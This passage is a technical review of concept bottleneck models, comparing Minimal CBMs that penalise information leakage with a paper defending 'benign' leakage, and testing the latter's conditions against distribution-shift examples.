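Havasi and colleagues used ordinary test sets, so how their side channel behaves on shifted data is an open question. An unfamiliar image can push the extra numbers in a hybrid CBM outside the range seen in training, but it cannot do this to yes/no values. The image can still produce the wrong yes/no values, or a combination that the label predictor has never received. Hard concepts also don't correct an encoder that detects the wrong thing, as in the webbed-feet example.

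### A penalty on extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* changes the loss instead. Its Minimal CBM is designed to have a real bottleneck, in which the score Zⱼ contains no information about the image X beyond the true concept Cⱼ, so that I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0. This quantity is too hard to compute, so training minimises an upper bound on it, the average KL divergence between the distribution of the score given the image and a distribution that depends only on the true concept.

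In practice the penalty is simple. The encoder adds random noise to each score zⱼ during training, and each score has a target tⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The loss for one example is

L_label + β Σⱼ L_concept,ⱼ + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

In the earlier example, logits of 5 and 8 encoded a wall's colour while adding almost nothing to the concept loss. The concept is present, so the target is 3 and, ignoring the noise, the new penalty is 4 for the logit of 5 and 25 for the logit of 8. Training therefore pulls both logits towards 3, and the noise masks any tiny difference that remains.

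The table compares a standard CBM with a Minimal CBM at the strongest penalty tested. "Hidden information" is the share of uncertainty about label-relevant hidden factors that the scores remove beyond what the true concepts remove.

| Dataset | Hidden information, standard | Hidden information, minimal | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
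| 3dshapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the penalty removed all the measured leakage. Label accuracy fell sharply because the listed concepts in these datasets carry little information about the label, so the standard CBM's near-perfect accuracy had depended on leaked information. The penalty hardly affected concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on the bird dataset. Even the weakest penalty removed all measured information about hidden factors unrelated to the label.

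A low leakage measurement can still be misleading. With the weakest penalty on 3dshapes, the scores retained only 2.5% of the information about the hidden factors (floor colour and wall colour, measured separately), but accuracy on the label, the object's shape, stayed at 100%. A score that encodes the shape directly may reveal very little about either colour.

On photographs, the penalty removed much less leakage. The paper suggests that complete removal is harder for varied images and may need a more capable network. The penalty itself could also be a reason. For a given image, the expected penalty is smallest when the score is 3(2P − 1), where P is the probability that the concept is present given everything in the image. In the webbed-feet example, the four combinations of water and feet give scores of about 2.84, 1.15, −1.15 and −2.84, so the background can still be identified from the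 score. With fixed targets, the penalty suppresses factors unrelated to the concept, but the encoder can lower the penalty by using factors that help predict the concept. Most hidden attributes in photographs do help predict it.

When users corrected only some of the concepts, Minimal CBMs with weak or medium penalties also responded best to corrections on the bird images and CIFAR-10. All these results come from data similar to the training data. Like the concept loss, the penalty is an average over training images, so it cannot discourage dependence on a factor that never varies in those images.

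### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal. If the concepts do not determine the label, I(Y; X | C) is greater than zero, and a model that uses only the concepts loses that information. According to the paper, this will usually be the case. Concept labels are expensive, nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need, and CBMs with automatically generated concept lists are still less accurate than ordinary networks.

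The argument about accuracy is sound, and the collapse on the robot-arm pictures is an extreme case of it. The paper then proposes that leakage can be benign. Suppose each concept's representation has two parts, one that a correction replaces and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the residuals hold all the information about the label that the concepts lack.
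- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The replaceable part C̄ᵢ adds as much information about the label as the true concept would. The subscript −i means all the other concepts, and Ĉ denotes their learned representations.

The second condition does not quite capture its purpose. Suppose there is one concept and one hidden factor, each present half the time, independently of the other, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. The ideal model stores the concept in the replaceable part and the hidden factor in the residual. Once the residual is known, the replaceable part adds one bit about the label, but the true concept alone gives zero bits, so this model fails the condition even though it separates the two perfectly.

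To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds the label loss that remains after correcting every concept:

L_int = E[ loss( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ]

After full correction, the label predictor has the true concepts C and the residuals R. With the usual loss for classes and a flexible enough predictor, the lowest possible value of L_int is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change the first term on the right, so minimising the loss means maximising the information in the residuals, which gives sufficiency. Localisation has no such proof. The paper's hypothesis is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where corrections put it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. To support this, an ordinary network was trained with no concept loss, and 22 of its neurons were overwritten with true concept values to compute L_int. After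 training, those neurons predicted their concepts with a mean AUC of about 81%.

The main experiment used bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid CBM, which has 500 unlabelled numbers beside its concept scores, was trained with the new loss and named 73.31% of species correctly, compared with 47.61% for an independent CBM with the same concepts. Mean concept AUC was almost the same, at 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the independent model. The hybrid also responded well to corrections, which it had not done without the new loss.

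The paper also compares how the hybrid and the independent CBM used the concepts, based on the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in each model's label predictor. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent CBMs from different training runs shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If five concepts had weights of 2 and the 500 other inputs had weights of 0.1, the concepts would fill the top five places but account for only a sixth of the total weight. On at least a quarter of all birds, the hybrid was right and the independent model was wrong. Both models used the same concepts, so the unlabelled numbers must matter a great deal, though a user who looks only at the five largest weights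 would not learn this.

The paper replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. The first point is reasonable, but the second confuses explaining a prediction with explaining the truth. An incomplete but leak-free model cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species, but its prediction depends only on the listed concepts, so a user can check its reasoning completely even when the answer is wrong.

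The hybrid also keeps its extra information in a side channel, not in the concept scores, so its results support a design close to Havasi and colleagues'. Where the information is kept matters when concepts are corrected. On an animal dataset with only nine concepts, the new loss made joint CBMs with ordinary soft scores more accurate than independent ones. The joint models' accuracy then dropped as corrections began, because each correction overwrote the score that held the leaked information.

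### Whether benign leakage stays benign

The paper sets aside shortcut learning and the harm that leakage can do after a distribution shift. If leakage is itself a kind of shortcut learning, as Makonnen and colleagues hold, this leaves out a large part of the problem. The experiments include no results on shifted data, and the two conditions refer only to a single distribution.

One example has four equally common species and a single listed concept, "striped". Species A and B are striped, and C and D are plain. In training, A and C always appear over water, and B and D always appear over land. A and C also have hooked beaks, while B and D have straight ones, but the list omits beak shape.

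One model stores the beak in its residual, and another stores the background. In both, the residual supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the species, and the replaceable part supplies the other. Both models meet both conditions exactly, have the same L_int and classify every training bird correctly. If the backgrounds become unrelated to the species, the first model is still always right, but the second is right only half the time, even after a user corrects "striped". If the backgrounds swap, the second model is always wrong, although guessing from the concept alone would be right half the time.

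Sufficiency makes this worse, because it requires the residuals to keep everything in the training images that predicts the label, whether or not it still does so out of distribution. Separating reliable features, such as the beak, from unreliable ones, such as the water, requires either knowing which features are reliable or having data in which the unreliable ones vary.

Results on noisy images support the same conclusion. The paper cites CEMs as an example of good conditioning, because random corrections during their training approximate L_int. Yet leakage poisoning left a fully corrected CEM far less accurate on noisy faces than the concepts alone allowed. MixCEM was much more robust on these images. Its loss also trains the label predictor without the residuals, whereas L_int always keeps them, so a label predictor trained with L_int need not learn to predict without them.

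The 2025 paper that introduced the CTL and ICL scores treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable. This is largely compatible with the case for benign leakage. When the concept list is incomplete, some of the information needed to predict the label is missing from the listed concepts, but this is no reason to store "hooked beak" in the score for "striped" if both are on the list. Doing so would also make corrections unreliable, because a user who corrected the "striped" score would erase the beak information that the label predictor had learned to use. "Always" may be slightly too strong for familiar data, where correlations such as that between grey wings and grey tails can help an encoder predict a concept that is hard to see.
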